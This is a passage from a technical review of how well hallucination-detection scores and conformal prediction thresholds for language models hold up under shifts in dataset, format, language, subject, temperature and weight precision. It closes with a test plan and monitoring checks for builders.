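| Feature given to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
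|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all hidden states | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Ten highest probabilities, every layer | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest probabilities, final layer | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |
| Covariance determinant (spread) | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

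Raw hidden states and attention did best on familiar data and kept their lead on new datasets in the same format. When the format changed, the lookback ratio fell almost to chance, and internal variance scored 0.106 higher than the best hidden-state feature. Most of this drop seems to come from the original probes failing to transfer, since probes trained on the new datasets worked well.

Srey and colleagues conclude that measures of spread and the highest output probabilities degrade less under shift than raw hidden states do. Their figures support this clearly for internal variance but only weakly for the output probabilities. When the format changed, the score for the ten highest final-layer probabilities fell by 0.165, compared with 0.188 for the average hidden state, but it was still the lower of the two after the change.

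The two rows of top probabilities also compare the final layer with all the layers, using the same labels and the same kind of probe. Adding the earlier layers, read through the logit lens, improved the score by 0.012 on the same dataset and by 0.037 on new datasets in the same format, but worsened it by 0.034 on new formats. This is only one model and one way of reading the layers, but it suggests that using more layers does not necessarily make a score more robust.

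The bottom two rows show a problem with training a probe on a single number. Such a probe can learn only whether a high value is good or bad, so it either keeps the feature's ranking or reverses it, which turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The entropy probe's average of 0.421 on new formats is therefore a poor guide to how well entropy ranks answers when used directly as an output score. That use requires no training, only the assumption that low entropy is good, but the benchmark comparison doesn't include it.

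The test on Gemma-3-12B showed the same broad pattern, but the order of the features changed substantially and none was best throughout. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network generally made transfer worse. Improving a probe's performance on familiar data may not improve transfer either. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the input of an otherwise unchanged model. This method outperformed ordinary linear probes on trivia, maths and medical questions, but transfer between very different datasets remained difficult.

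### Prompts and labels

Changing the prompt can weaken a score even when the questions stay the same. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B for only the answer, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning. On the multiple-choice datasets, the one-sentence prompt generally gave the lowest AUROCs, and the step-by-step prompt recovered part of the loss. Reasoning did not make the models' answers less accurate. Srey and colleagues attribute the low AUROCs to the single sentence of reasoning, which they say adds formulaic text with little information about correctness.

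Maths was an exception. Reasoning made Gemma more accurate on MATH-500 and made its right and wrong answers easier to separate. A builder who switches from direct answers to reasoning should test the score again, because it can work better or worse after the switch.

Poor training labels can also make a signal look weak. Srey and colleagues trained probes on labels from a language-model judge, from AlignScore (a model that checks whether one text supports another) and from ROUGE, which counts words shared with the reference answer. On the same test labels, probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. This comparison favours those probes because the judge also produced the test labels, but the judge also agreed better with a human. On 100 SciQ answers, it agreed 94% of the time, compared with 55% for the ROUGE-L variant. On PopQA, the gap was much smaller, at 97%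 to 95%.

A judge can also fail on new material. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite worked well on short answers but marked every claim as true in a hand-checked sample about books. For the long-form test, the researchers switched to GPT-5.4-Mini, which agreed more closely with the human checker on that material.

### From short answers to long texts

For that test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets and applied them to texts of up to 512 tokens. Three models wrote these texts, which were about people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. One language model split the texts into single factual claims and another labelled each claim. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of topics, with standard errors of about 0.01. Energy is an output score computed from the raw logits.

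| Score | Training data | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | none | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Energy | none | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy, five responses | none | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Internal variance | short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Ten highest probabilities, every layer | short answers | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Last hidden state | short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
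| Last hidden state | 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |

Energy and semantic entropy beat every probe in the table on Gemma, and plain token entropy matched the best probe on Llama. A probe was slightly ahead only on Qwen. Averaging several probes raised the best trained result to 0.615 on Gemma and 0.664 on Llama, but the overall comparison stayed the same.

Internal variance includes token entropy but never beat token entropy alone. The measures of spread and the 7,000 labels therefore added nothing here to an output score that needs no training, although internal variance had been the most robust feature on the benchmarks. Results also differed widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On Qwen, internal variance scored 0.778 for films but only 0.593 for events.

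Even a small shift can hurt the probes trained on biographies. On Qwen, the last-hidden-state probe scored 0.78 on biographies from the same set as its training claims, but 0.65 on a second set with different people and a slightly different prompt. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because the judge had reference evidence for the first set but not the second.

The hidden states can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. When Qwen3-4B processed Gemma's claims, internal variance reached 0.629, compared with 0.591 using Gemma's own states. An open model can therefore supply the hidden states for scoring a closed model's text. The result also suggests that the score partly measures a claim's plausibility to language models in general, not just information specific to the hidden layers of the model that wrote it.

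### Signature maps compared with probes

Signature maps, the grids of differences between layers, also perform worse than raw hidden states on familiar data and better on other data. Badash and colleagues trained on each of their datasets and tested on all the others. The table gives the signature map's lead over a linear probe in percentage points of AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve.

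| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |

The sign of the difference changes in the same way for all three models, which is better evidence than any single difference. However, the lead is small compared with the drop in AUPRC when signature maps are trained on one dataset and tested on another. With Mistral, their AUPRC on HotpotQA was 72.8% after training on HotpotQA, 59.2% after training on film reviews and 53.8% after training on questions about film roles. The first result shows that HotpotQA still has a usable signal, so the two lower results reflect the trained reader's failure to use it.

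On TriviaQA, the classifier trained on film reviews reached 71.2%, while the one trained on TriviaQA itself reached only 55.0%. This is hard to explain. Either training on film reviews produced a much better rule for trivia than training on trivia did, or the table contains an error.

Probes are the main baseline because, like signature maps, they read hidden states and need little compute. Badash and colleagues dismiss simple output scores as brittle under distribution shift, yet in Orgad and colleagues' transfer tests, probes rarely beat an untrained output score. Beating a transferred probe by one to three points is therefore a low bar, and it doesn't show whether signature maps would beat token entropy on the same data.

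The researchers also changed the model instead of the questions. They trained both classifiers on the full-precision Qwen3-14B and tested them on a version that stores each weight in 4 bits. Operators often store weights this way to save memory, but it slightly alters every hidden state.

| Dataset | Signature map | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.939 | 0.903 |
| MMLU | 0.730 | 0.659 |
| Movies | 0.960 | 0.973 |
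| WinoBias | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| WinoGrande | 0.555 | 0.549 |
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.800 |

Without MMLU, the two-point lead in the mean shrinks to 0.7 points. The comparison also lacks matching full-precision figures, so it shows which method scored higher on the 4-bit model but not which method's score dropped less from full precision.

### Retraining on reworded statements

The transfer tests mostly reveal failures of the trained probes. To look for loss of the signal itself, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of true and false statements and trained new probes on the changed versions. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, reversed the clause order, inserted negations, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models on four datasets, including True-False, a collection of simple factual statements.

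For each version, they measured the AUROC of a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True). They also measured the statements' average perplexity, which is high when the wording is unfamiliar to the model. When a straight line is fitted to AUROC against perplexity, a more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as the wording becomes less familiar. The table shows the slopes for five models on True-False.

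| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original statements, and P(True) then fell faster than either probe. The order reversed on the 70B model, where the neural-network probe declined more steeply than on any other model and P(True) fell slightly less than on the smaller ones. P(True) fell faster than the neural-network probe on six of the ten models, but on four of those six the slopes differed by 0.08 or less.

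Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, and several are. The perplexities also come from the model being tested, so one unit may represent a different change in wording for each model. If a large model's perplexities span a narrower range, the same fall in AUROC gives a steeper slope. The slopes are therefore safer for comparing methods within one model than for comparing models.

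A flat slope can also mean that a method performed poorly from the start. Gemma-3-4B's linear probe had a slope and standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, and it is more likely that the probe never learned anything than that it was perfectly robust. On virology questions from MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's neural-network probe had a slope of only −0.05, but its AUROC was 0.59 to begin with.

The signal could vary across subjects even when accuracy was high. Llama-3.1-8B answered 86% of both the sociology and the world-history questions in MMLU correctly, but the slope was −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for world history. The history questions were about ten times as long, which may explain part of the difference.

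Earlier work had found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on negated statements, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC didn't fall, so the signal was still present and the earlier failure came from the probes. P(True) did get worse on negated statements, although their perplexity had barely changed. On translated statements, the AUROC of the retrained probes dropped sharply, even though perplexity hardly rose.

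The experiment may overstate how much of the signal is lost when the wording changes. The researchers chose the best layer on the original wording and kept it for every changed version, so the signal could have remained at another layer. The probes also read only the last token, and reversing the clause order changes which word comes last. Adding stray punctuation every few characters is a stress test, since most users wouldn't type that way.

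### Another language and another set of questions

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic with a detector that uses all the kinds of signal discussed so far. A small neural network takes in measures of how hidden states and attention change between layers, along with summaries of the token probabilities. Both languages used the same 772 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for each training and test language.

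| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |

SILMA's English detector dropped from 0.700 on English to 0.433 on Arabic, but a detector trained on Arabic reached 0.789. The signal was therefore stronger in Arabic, and the English detector failed to pick it up. With Phi-4-mini, the English detector worked on Arabic as well as the Arabic detector did. Aya's detector transferred well from English to Arabic but badly from Arabic to English, so a builder needs to test the direction the system will use.

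Alansari and colleagues chose models that support Arabic and let them write their own Arabic answers, while Haller and colleagues had models read machine-translated statements. This difference may explain why the Arabic results were good even though translation worsened the results in Haller and colleagues' test.

For the cross-language tests, they also rescaled each feature separately in the training and test sets, which removes overall differences between the languages, such as lower token probabilities in Arabic. This requires a batch of unlabelled answers in the new language, so a system can't do it for the first question it receives. The same-language tests used ordinary rescaling based on the training set, so the comparison between the two kinds of test is slightly uneven.

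HalluScore, an Arabic benchmark that also covers culture, religion and mathematical reasoning, provided different questions in the same language. Averaged over the six models, detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA reached 0.70 on HalluScore, compared with 0.68 for detectors trained on HalluScore. With Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on TruthfulQA reached 0.718 and the one trained on HalluScore only 0.570.

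The transferred detector shows that Phi-4-mini had a signal on HalluScore, although the formula above suggests that much of it was lost. The apparent loss is probably due to a shortage of correct answers, since 197 of the 206 test answers are wrong. The native detector's F1 score of 97.77%, with no variation between runs, is the result of calling every answer wrong, so it is not evidence that the detector can tell correct answers from wrong ones. With only nine correct answers, the AUROC of a useless score would typically land about 0.10 above or below 0.5, so even the gap between 0.718 and 0.570 is uncertain.

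Hidden-state features were the most useful group on the same dataset and across the two Arabic datasets. Across languages, attention and probability features more often matched or beat them, especially in combination. Probability features were the weakest group on their own, but using them also required training the neural network, so their poor transfer doesn't show that an untrained output score would fail.

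### A test plan

A builder can test for both failures with one source dataset and three targets, using 200 training questions and 200 test questions from each.

1. Choose targets that resemble the expected changes: another subject in the same format, another answer format, and the source questions in new wording. Keep every rewording on the same side of the training–test split as its original question.
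2. Sample ten responses per question and label them by meaning. Hand-check 100 labels from each dataset, and count the right and wrong answers. If either group has fewer than about 50 answers in the test set, add questions.
3. Use the same controls as in the earlier comparison of layers and output: two untrained output scores, plus an output classifier, a last-layer probe and the layer score, all trained on the same labels.
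4. Choose the layer, the direction of each score and any rescaling on the source data only. Test each trained score on the source and then on every target without changing it.
5. Retrain the classifiers on each target and test them there, this time choosing the layer again. If the AUROC recovers, the problem was reader failure. If it stays low despite enough labels of both kinds, the signal has probably weakened.
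6. For the reworded questions, score the original answers under the new wording as well as freshly sampled ones. The original answers isolate the change in the score, whereas fresh answers also include changes in what the model says.
7. Compute the AUROC over all answers and again over pairs of answers to the same question. Resample whole questions to find the uncertainty in the layer score's lead over the best output score.

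The layer score is worth using without target labels if, before retraining, it beats the best output score on the targets by more than the uncertainty in the comparison. If it does so only after retraining, the builder needs labelled answers from every new setting. If it still doesn't after retraining, the output score is the better choice because it takes less compute.

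## Checking coverage when calibration and test questions differ

A conformal threshold stays fixed after calibration, so prediction sets for questions on a new subject can leave out the right answer far more often than the target error rate allows, even if the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### When every score drops by 0.2

In the earlier nine-question example, the nonconformity threshold for a 20% target was 0.40, so an answer needed a reliability of at least 0.60. Suppose the system then receives nine questions from another subject, and the only other difference is that each answer's reliability is 0.2 lower.

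| | Calibration subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconformity of the best right answer | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.40, ∞ | 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.53, 0.55, 0.60, ∞ |
| Questions covered at a threshold of 0.40 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Miscoverage | 11% | 67% |

The AUROC is the same for both subjects because subtracting 0.2 from every score doesn't change their order. A threshold of 0.60 would cover eight questions again, but finding that threshold requires labelled questions from the new subject or some other knowledge of the shift.

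The sets also become smaller. On the old subject, a right answer scoring 0.75 and a wrong one scoring 0.62 both enter the set. On the new subject, their scores fall to 0.55 and 0.42, and neither does. A falling average set size can therefore be a sign that the sets are missing right answers. If the scores rose by 0.2 instead, the system would miss fewer right answers but return more wrong ones.

*SConU* reports cross-subject tests in which the miss rate was far above its target. With Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold calibrated on psychology questions for a target miss rate of 28% missed the right option on 83% of maths questions. With Qwen2.5-32B, a threshold calibrated on biology for a 20% target missed it on 56% of chemistry questions. Calibrating on psychology or biology often gave an average set size below 1 on other subjects, so many of the sets were empty.

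Part of the problem is that some answer pools lack the right option, which limits how low the risk can go. For Qwen2.5-32B, *SConU* reports a minimum risk of 1.5% in psychology and 16.4% in chemistry. To stay within 20% in chemistry, a system must therefore filter out the right answer on fewer than 4 questions in 100.

### What rescaling removes

Layerwise CP, the conformal method built on LI, is less exposed to a uniform drop because it rescales LI within each answer pool. Suppose a new subject multiplies every LI in a pool by a positive number $a$ and adds $b$. Leaving out the tiny constant in the denominator, the rescaled value is

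$$\frac{(a\,LI_j+b)-(a\min_m LI_m+b)}{(a\max_m LI_m+b)-(a\min_m LI_m+b)}=\frac{LI_j-\min_m LI_m}{\max_m LI_m-\min_m LI_m}$$

In the earlier ten-response example, A, B and C had LIs of 4.0, 5.0 and 1.0, which rescaling turned into 0.75, 1 and 0. If all three LIs dropped by 3, to 1.0, 2.0 and −2.0, the rescaled values would stay the same.

This calculation doesn't depend on hidden layers. Rescaling output log-probabilities in the same way would give them the same protection. Stable coverage on new subjects is therefore evidence for using hidden layers only if the output baseline is rescaled too.

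Rescaling also prevents many empty sets. In a multiple-choice pool with at least two different letters, the letter with the highest LI has a combined score above 0.5 on any subject, and a unanimous letter scores exactly 0.5. Layerwise CP therefore returns at least one option for every question when the nonconformity threshold is 0.5 or more. *SConU* uses frequency alone across subjects, so every option can score below 0.5. If the most common of ten options gets 30% of the votes, its nonconformity is 0.70, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves the set empty.

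Rescaling gives only limited protection, because frequency makes up half of the combined score and isn't rescaled. If a correct answer's share of the votes falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its combined score still drops by 0.1. Rescaling also can't correct a change in the gaps between answers. If only B's LI fell, from 5.0 to 3.0, its rescaled value would drop from 1 to 0.67 and A would overtake it.

But rescaling also discards the overall level of LI, which might have shown that the question gave little support to any of the answers. After rescaling, a pool with LIs of 5, 4 and 1 looks the same as one with LIs of −5, −6 and −9.

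### Layerwise CP across subjects

Wang and colleagues tested Layerwise CP on MMLU-Pro by calibrating on one discipline and testing on another. They adopted a protocol that uses up to 500 questions from each of the benchmark's 14 disciplines. They used the same five models as in the matched tests and compared the results with those of SConU-Pro, the baseline that can refuse unusually uncertain questions. Each cell shows the figure for SConU-Pro first, then the one for Layerwise CP.

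| Model | Miscoverage | Average set size | Size-stratified miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.153 / 0.128 | 2.31 / 1.91 | 0.221 / 0.197 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.145 / 0.120 | 2.18 / 1.82 | 0.214 / 0.189 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.136 / 0.110 | 2.03 / 1.68 | 0.203 / 0.178 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 / 0.114 | 2.10 / 1.74 | 0.208 / 0.183 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.148 / 0.123 | 2.24 / 1.87 | 0.218 / 0.221 |
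| Mean | 0.144 / 0.119 | 2.17 / 1.80 | 0.213 / 0.194 |

On all five models, layerwise CP produced smaller prediction sets that missed fewer right answers. Only Vicuna's size-stratified miscoverage got worse. The gains were larger than on matched medical questions, where the sets shrank by only about 4%. Wang and colleagues report that results improved for most pairs of disciplines, and that set size fell most on difficult transfers involving maths, physics, chemistry and engineering.

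For a single pair of subjects with a fixed ranking, moving the threshold can reduce miscoverage only by increasing set size, and vice versa. Across many pairs, however, both averages can fall without a better ranking. Suppose the threshold is far too strict for one pair and far too loose for another. The first pair then accounts for most of the misses and the second for most of the extra answers, so rescaling the scores to a common scale could reduce both averages.

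The table of results gives no target error rate. All ten miscoverage figures are between 11.0% and 15.3%, so they would meet a target of 20% or 30% but miss one of 10%. *SConU*'s protocol sets each model's target at or just above the largest risk floor of any subject, which gave 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Wang and colleagues also plot cross-subject results at 10%, 20% and 30%, and don't say which of these the table summarises.

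Layerwise CP's results on matched MMLU-Pro questions don't settle whether the cross-subject table used a 20% or a 10% target. If it used 20%, changing the subject lowered miscoverage from 16.9% to 11.9%, which would be odd because every switch from a hard subject to an easy one is matched by a switch in the other direction. With a 10% target, miscoverage would have risen as expected, from 8.7% to 11.9%, but the method would have missed its target on average. A 10% target also fits badly with the 27% risk floor that *SConU* found for Llama on at least one subject. The table therefore supports a comparison between the two methods, but not a claim that either met its target.

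The SConU-Pro baseline is also uncertain. In the original tests with Llama-3.1-8B calibrated on psychology or biology, SConU-Pro returned exactly one option for every question it answered, but it averages 2.10 options in the table above. The difference could come from averaging over more calibration subjects, using a stricter target, or using a version of SConU-Pro that answers every question instead of refusing some.

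Wang and colleagues don't claim that layer scores restore the conformal guarantee when the subjects differ.

### Weighting the calibration questions

Another approach leaves the score alone and changes the threshold. If new questions resemble some calibration questions more than others, the similar ones should count for more. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, build on weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each calibration question gets a weight $r_i$, which says how much more common such questions are in use than in the calibration data. The threshold for a new question $x$ with weight $r_x$ is

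$$\hat q(x)=\min\Big\{q:\ \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j+r_x}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\Big\}$$

If no finite value of $q$ is large enough, the threshold is infinite and the system returns the whole pool. When all weights equal 1, the formula gives the ordinary threshold.

Suppose the ninth calibration question in the example had a score of 0.55 instead of infinity. Calculation questions are twice as common in use as in the calibration data, where the three calculation questions scored 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55. Each of these gets a weight of 2 and each of the other six questions gets 0.5, for a total of 9. A new calculation question adds 2, making 11, so with a 20% target, the scores at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 8.8 (80% of 11). Scores up to 0.40 have a combined weight of only 7, so the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

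The guarantee for this method requires that only the mix of questions changes. Questions with the same features must have the same distribution of right answers, and hence of scores, in both settings. The builder also has to know the weights. One can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones:

$$r(x)=\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{calibration}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(\text{calibration})}{P(\text{new})}$$

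With equal numbers of both kinds, a prompt that the classifier considers 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

A change of subject is a hard case for this method because a classifier can easily tell law questions from chemistry questions. It then gives the calibration questions weights near zero and the new question a very large weight. In the example, even a weight of 3 for the new question would raise the denominator to 12 and the required weight to 9.6. That exceeds the total weight of the calibration questions, so the system would return every answer.

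### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

Lin and colleagues address this problem in two ways. They run the classifier on sentence embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that place questions with similar meanings close together. They also replace the new question's weight with $\lambda$, the largest weight of any calibration question:

$$\hat q=\min\Big\{q:\ \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} \hat w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat w_j+\lambda}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\Big\},\qquad \lambda=\max_i \hat w_i$$

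Here $\hat w_i$ is the estimated weight. The threshold is now the same for the whole batch of new questions, so one extreme question can't make it infinite.

Uneven weights still reduce the amount of useful calibration data. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i \hat w_i)^2}{\sum_i \hat w_i^2}$$

In the example this is 81/13.5 = 6, so the nine weighted questions are equivalent to about six equally weighted ones. The lowest target that gives a finite threshold is $\lambda/(\sum_j\hat w_j+\lambda)$, which is 2/11 or 18%, compared with 10% for nine equally weighted questions.

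Lin and colleagues proved that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ minus a penalty. The penalty is small when the heavily weighted calibration questions have nearly the same score distribution as the new question, even if the texts look very different. A layer score would therefore have a smaller penalty than an output score if its distribution changed less between subjects. A builder can't check this without labels, because calculating the penalty requires the scores of the right answers to the new questions.

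The experiments used 17 subjects from MMLU, which gave 272 ordered pairs. The score was one minus the option's output probability, and the target was 90% coverage. For each of 16 models, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. The weighted method raised the median coverage of every model and reduced the number of severe failures, but it produced modestly larger sets. Different embedding models and classifiers gave similar results.

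The largest gains came where ordinary coverage had been lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift instead of enlarging all sets equally. But enlarging all sets equally would also raise coverage most where it had been lowest, because coverage can't exceed 100% and those cases had the most room to improve. A better test would compare the weighted method with a uniformly looser threshold that returns the same average number of answers.

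The method needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new setting, which a system doesn't have when the first user arrives. The method accepts any nonconformity score, so one could combine it with LI, but the experiments used only output scores and multiple-choice questions.

### Changing the model settings on the same task

Coverage can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights with temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The score was again one minus the option's probability, so the temperature changed it directly.

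The table gives average coverage over the eight models when the system runs with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5. Matched calibration uses this configuration, and mismatched calibration uses each of the other eleven. The target coverage is 0.90.

| Dataset | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
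| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the sets built with mismatched calibration left out the right option on 36% of questions instead of 10%. They were again smaller, averaging 4.0 options compared with 7.1 for matched calibration. The matched sets contained most of the roughly ten options, so this score was not useful even with a correct threshold.

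The earlier softmax example with three logits shows how temperature causes this. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 cuts the second option's probability from 0.31 to 0.12, which raises its nonconformity from 0.69 to 0.88. The order of the options doesn't change, but a threshold of 0.75 calibrated at temperature 2 will reject the second option at 0.5, even if it is the right answer.

The effect reverses when the right option usually ranks first. The top option's nonconformity is 0.13 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.49 at 2, so a threshold of 0.20 calibrated at the lower temperature produces an empty set at the higher one. This probably explains the results for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, which asks for the category of an encyclopedia entry. With 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5, mismatched calibration gave 0.946 coverage, above the target. Across all four running temperatures, Doula and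 Mühlhäuser found average coverage of only 0.567, and 0.220 with the worst calibration. A builder therefore can't assume that a given change of settings will always make the sets too small, or always make them too large.

The effect of weight precision is less clear. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or precision is enough to cause failures, but only two of the eleven mismatched configurations in the table change precision alone. The other nine change the temperature. Their later averages fix the precision or the temperature at which the system runs but still include calibrations at other temperatures, so they are strong evidence about temperature but don't isolate the effect of precision.

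Weighting by question similarity can't repair these failures because the questions are the same before and after the change, so the correct weights are all 1. Doula and Mühlhäuser instead calibrated a threshold for each configuration and used the largest one. This restored average coverage on MMLU-Pro to 0.92, with 7.5 options per set. A more elaborate version, which estimates the current configuration from the probabilities, reached 0.97 with 8.6 options. Pooling the calibration data from all configurations gave only 0.686, because pooling guarantees average coverage over a stable mixture of configurations but not coverage for each one.

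### What changed settings mean for layer scores

The audit covered only output scores, but the way layer scores are calculated shows what can affect them. Temperature is applied after the last layer, so for a fixed question and answer it can't change the hidden states or the results that a probe, CoE or a signature map computes from them. LI also stays the same if the program always applies the logit lens at a temperature of 1.

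Layerwise CP still depends on temperature through sampling. A higher temperature spreads the samples over more answers, which changes each answer's frequency and the minimum and maximum that the method uses for rescaling. A threshold calibrated at one temperature may therefore fail at another, even though each answer's LI is unchanged.

Output scores can avoid the direct effect of temperature as easily as layer scores can. The program can save the original logits and compute the score at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature it uses for sampling. For one-token answers, rescaling within a fixed pool also works, because temperature multiplies all differences between log-probabilities by the same factor.

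A change in weight precision is a more serious concern because it alters the hidden states at every layer. Small changes at each layer could add up in LI's sum, and scores such as CoE-C depend on the absolute size of the hidden states. The earlier test of signature maps on a 4-bit model measured only ranking, so it doesn't establish whether a threshold from the full-precision model would have kept its coverage.

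### Checks before relying on a threshold

The most informative check is to apply the unchanged threshold to labelled questions from the setting where the system will run. With 1,000 calibration questions, a 10% target miss rate and 200 of these test questions, a working threshold should give about 20 misses. With such a threshold, 30 or more misses would occur by chance only about 2 or 3 times in 100. The builder should count pools that contain no right answer separately from right answers that the threshold rejected.

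If the threshold fails, the simplest remedy is usually to recalibrate on labelled questions from the new setting. With 100 such questions and a 10% target, actual coverage varies by about 3 percentage points either way between calibration sets, far less than the errors of 25 points or more that mismatched thresholds produced on MMLU-Pro. The builder needs separate questions to test the new threshold.

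When labels aren't available, the builder can weight the calibration questions and check the effective sample size. If 2,000 calibration questions have an effective sample size of only 30, they contain little information about the new setting. If the builder expects questions from several known subjects, they can also calibrate on each subject and use the largest threshold, as in the audit, but this protects coverage only for those subjects.

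Results should include coverage for each subject and for the worst pair of subjects, along with the average. They should also include the share of empty sets alongside set sizes and, for methods that can refuse, the share of questions answered.

The threshold should also be recorded with the settings that produced it: the model version, weight precision, temperature, top-p, prompt, number of responses and answer parser. If any of these change, coverage should be tested again, even if accuracy stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend stating whether the guarantee is meant for one fixed configuration, a stable mixture of several or an unknown one, because each needs a different calibration.

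A running system can track the share of empty sets, the average set size and the typical score of the top answer without any labels. For Layerwise CP, it should log LI before rescaling, because the top rescaled value in a mixed pool is always about 1, even if every answer's LI drops. A sudden change in these figures is a reason to label a new sample. Steady figures are weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because they may not change when a model starts confidently repeating one wrong answer.
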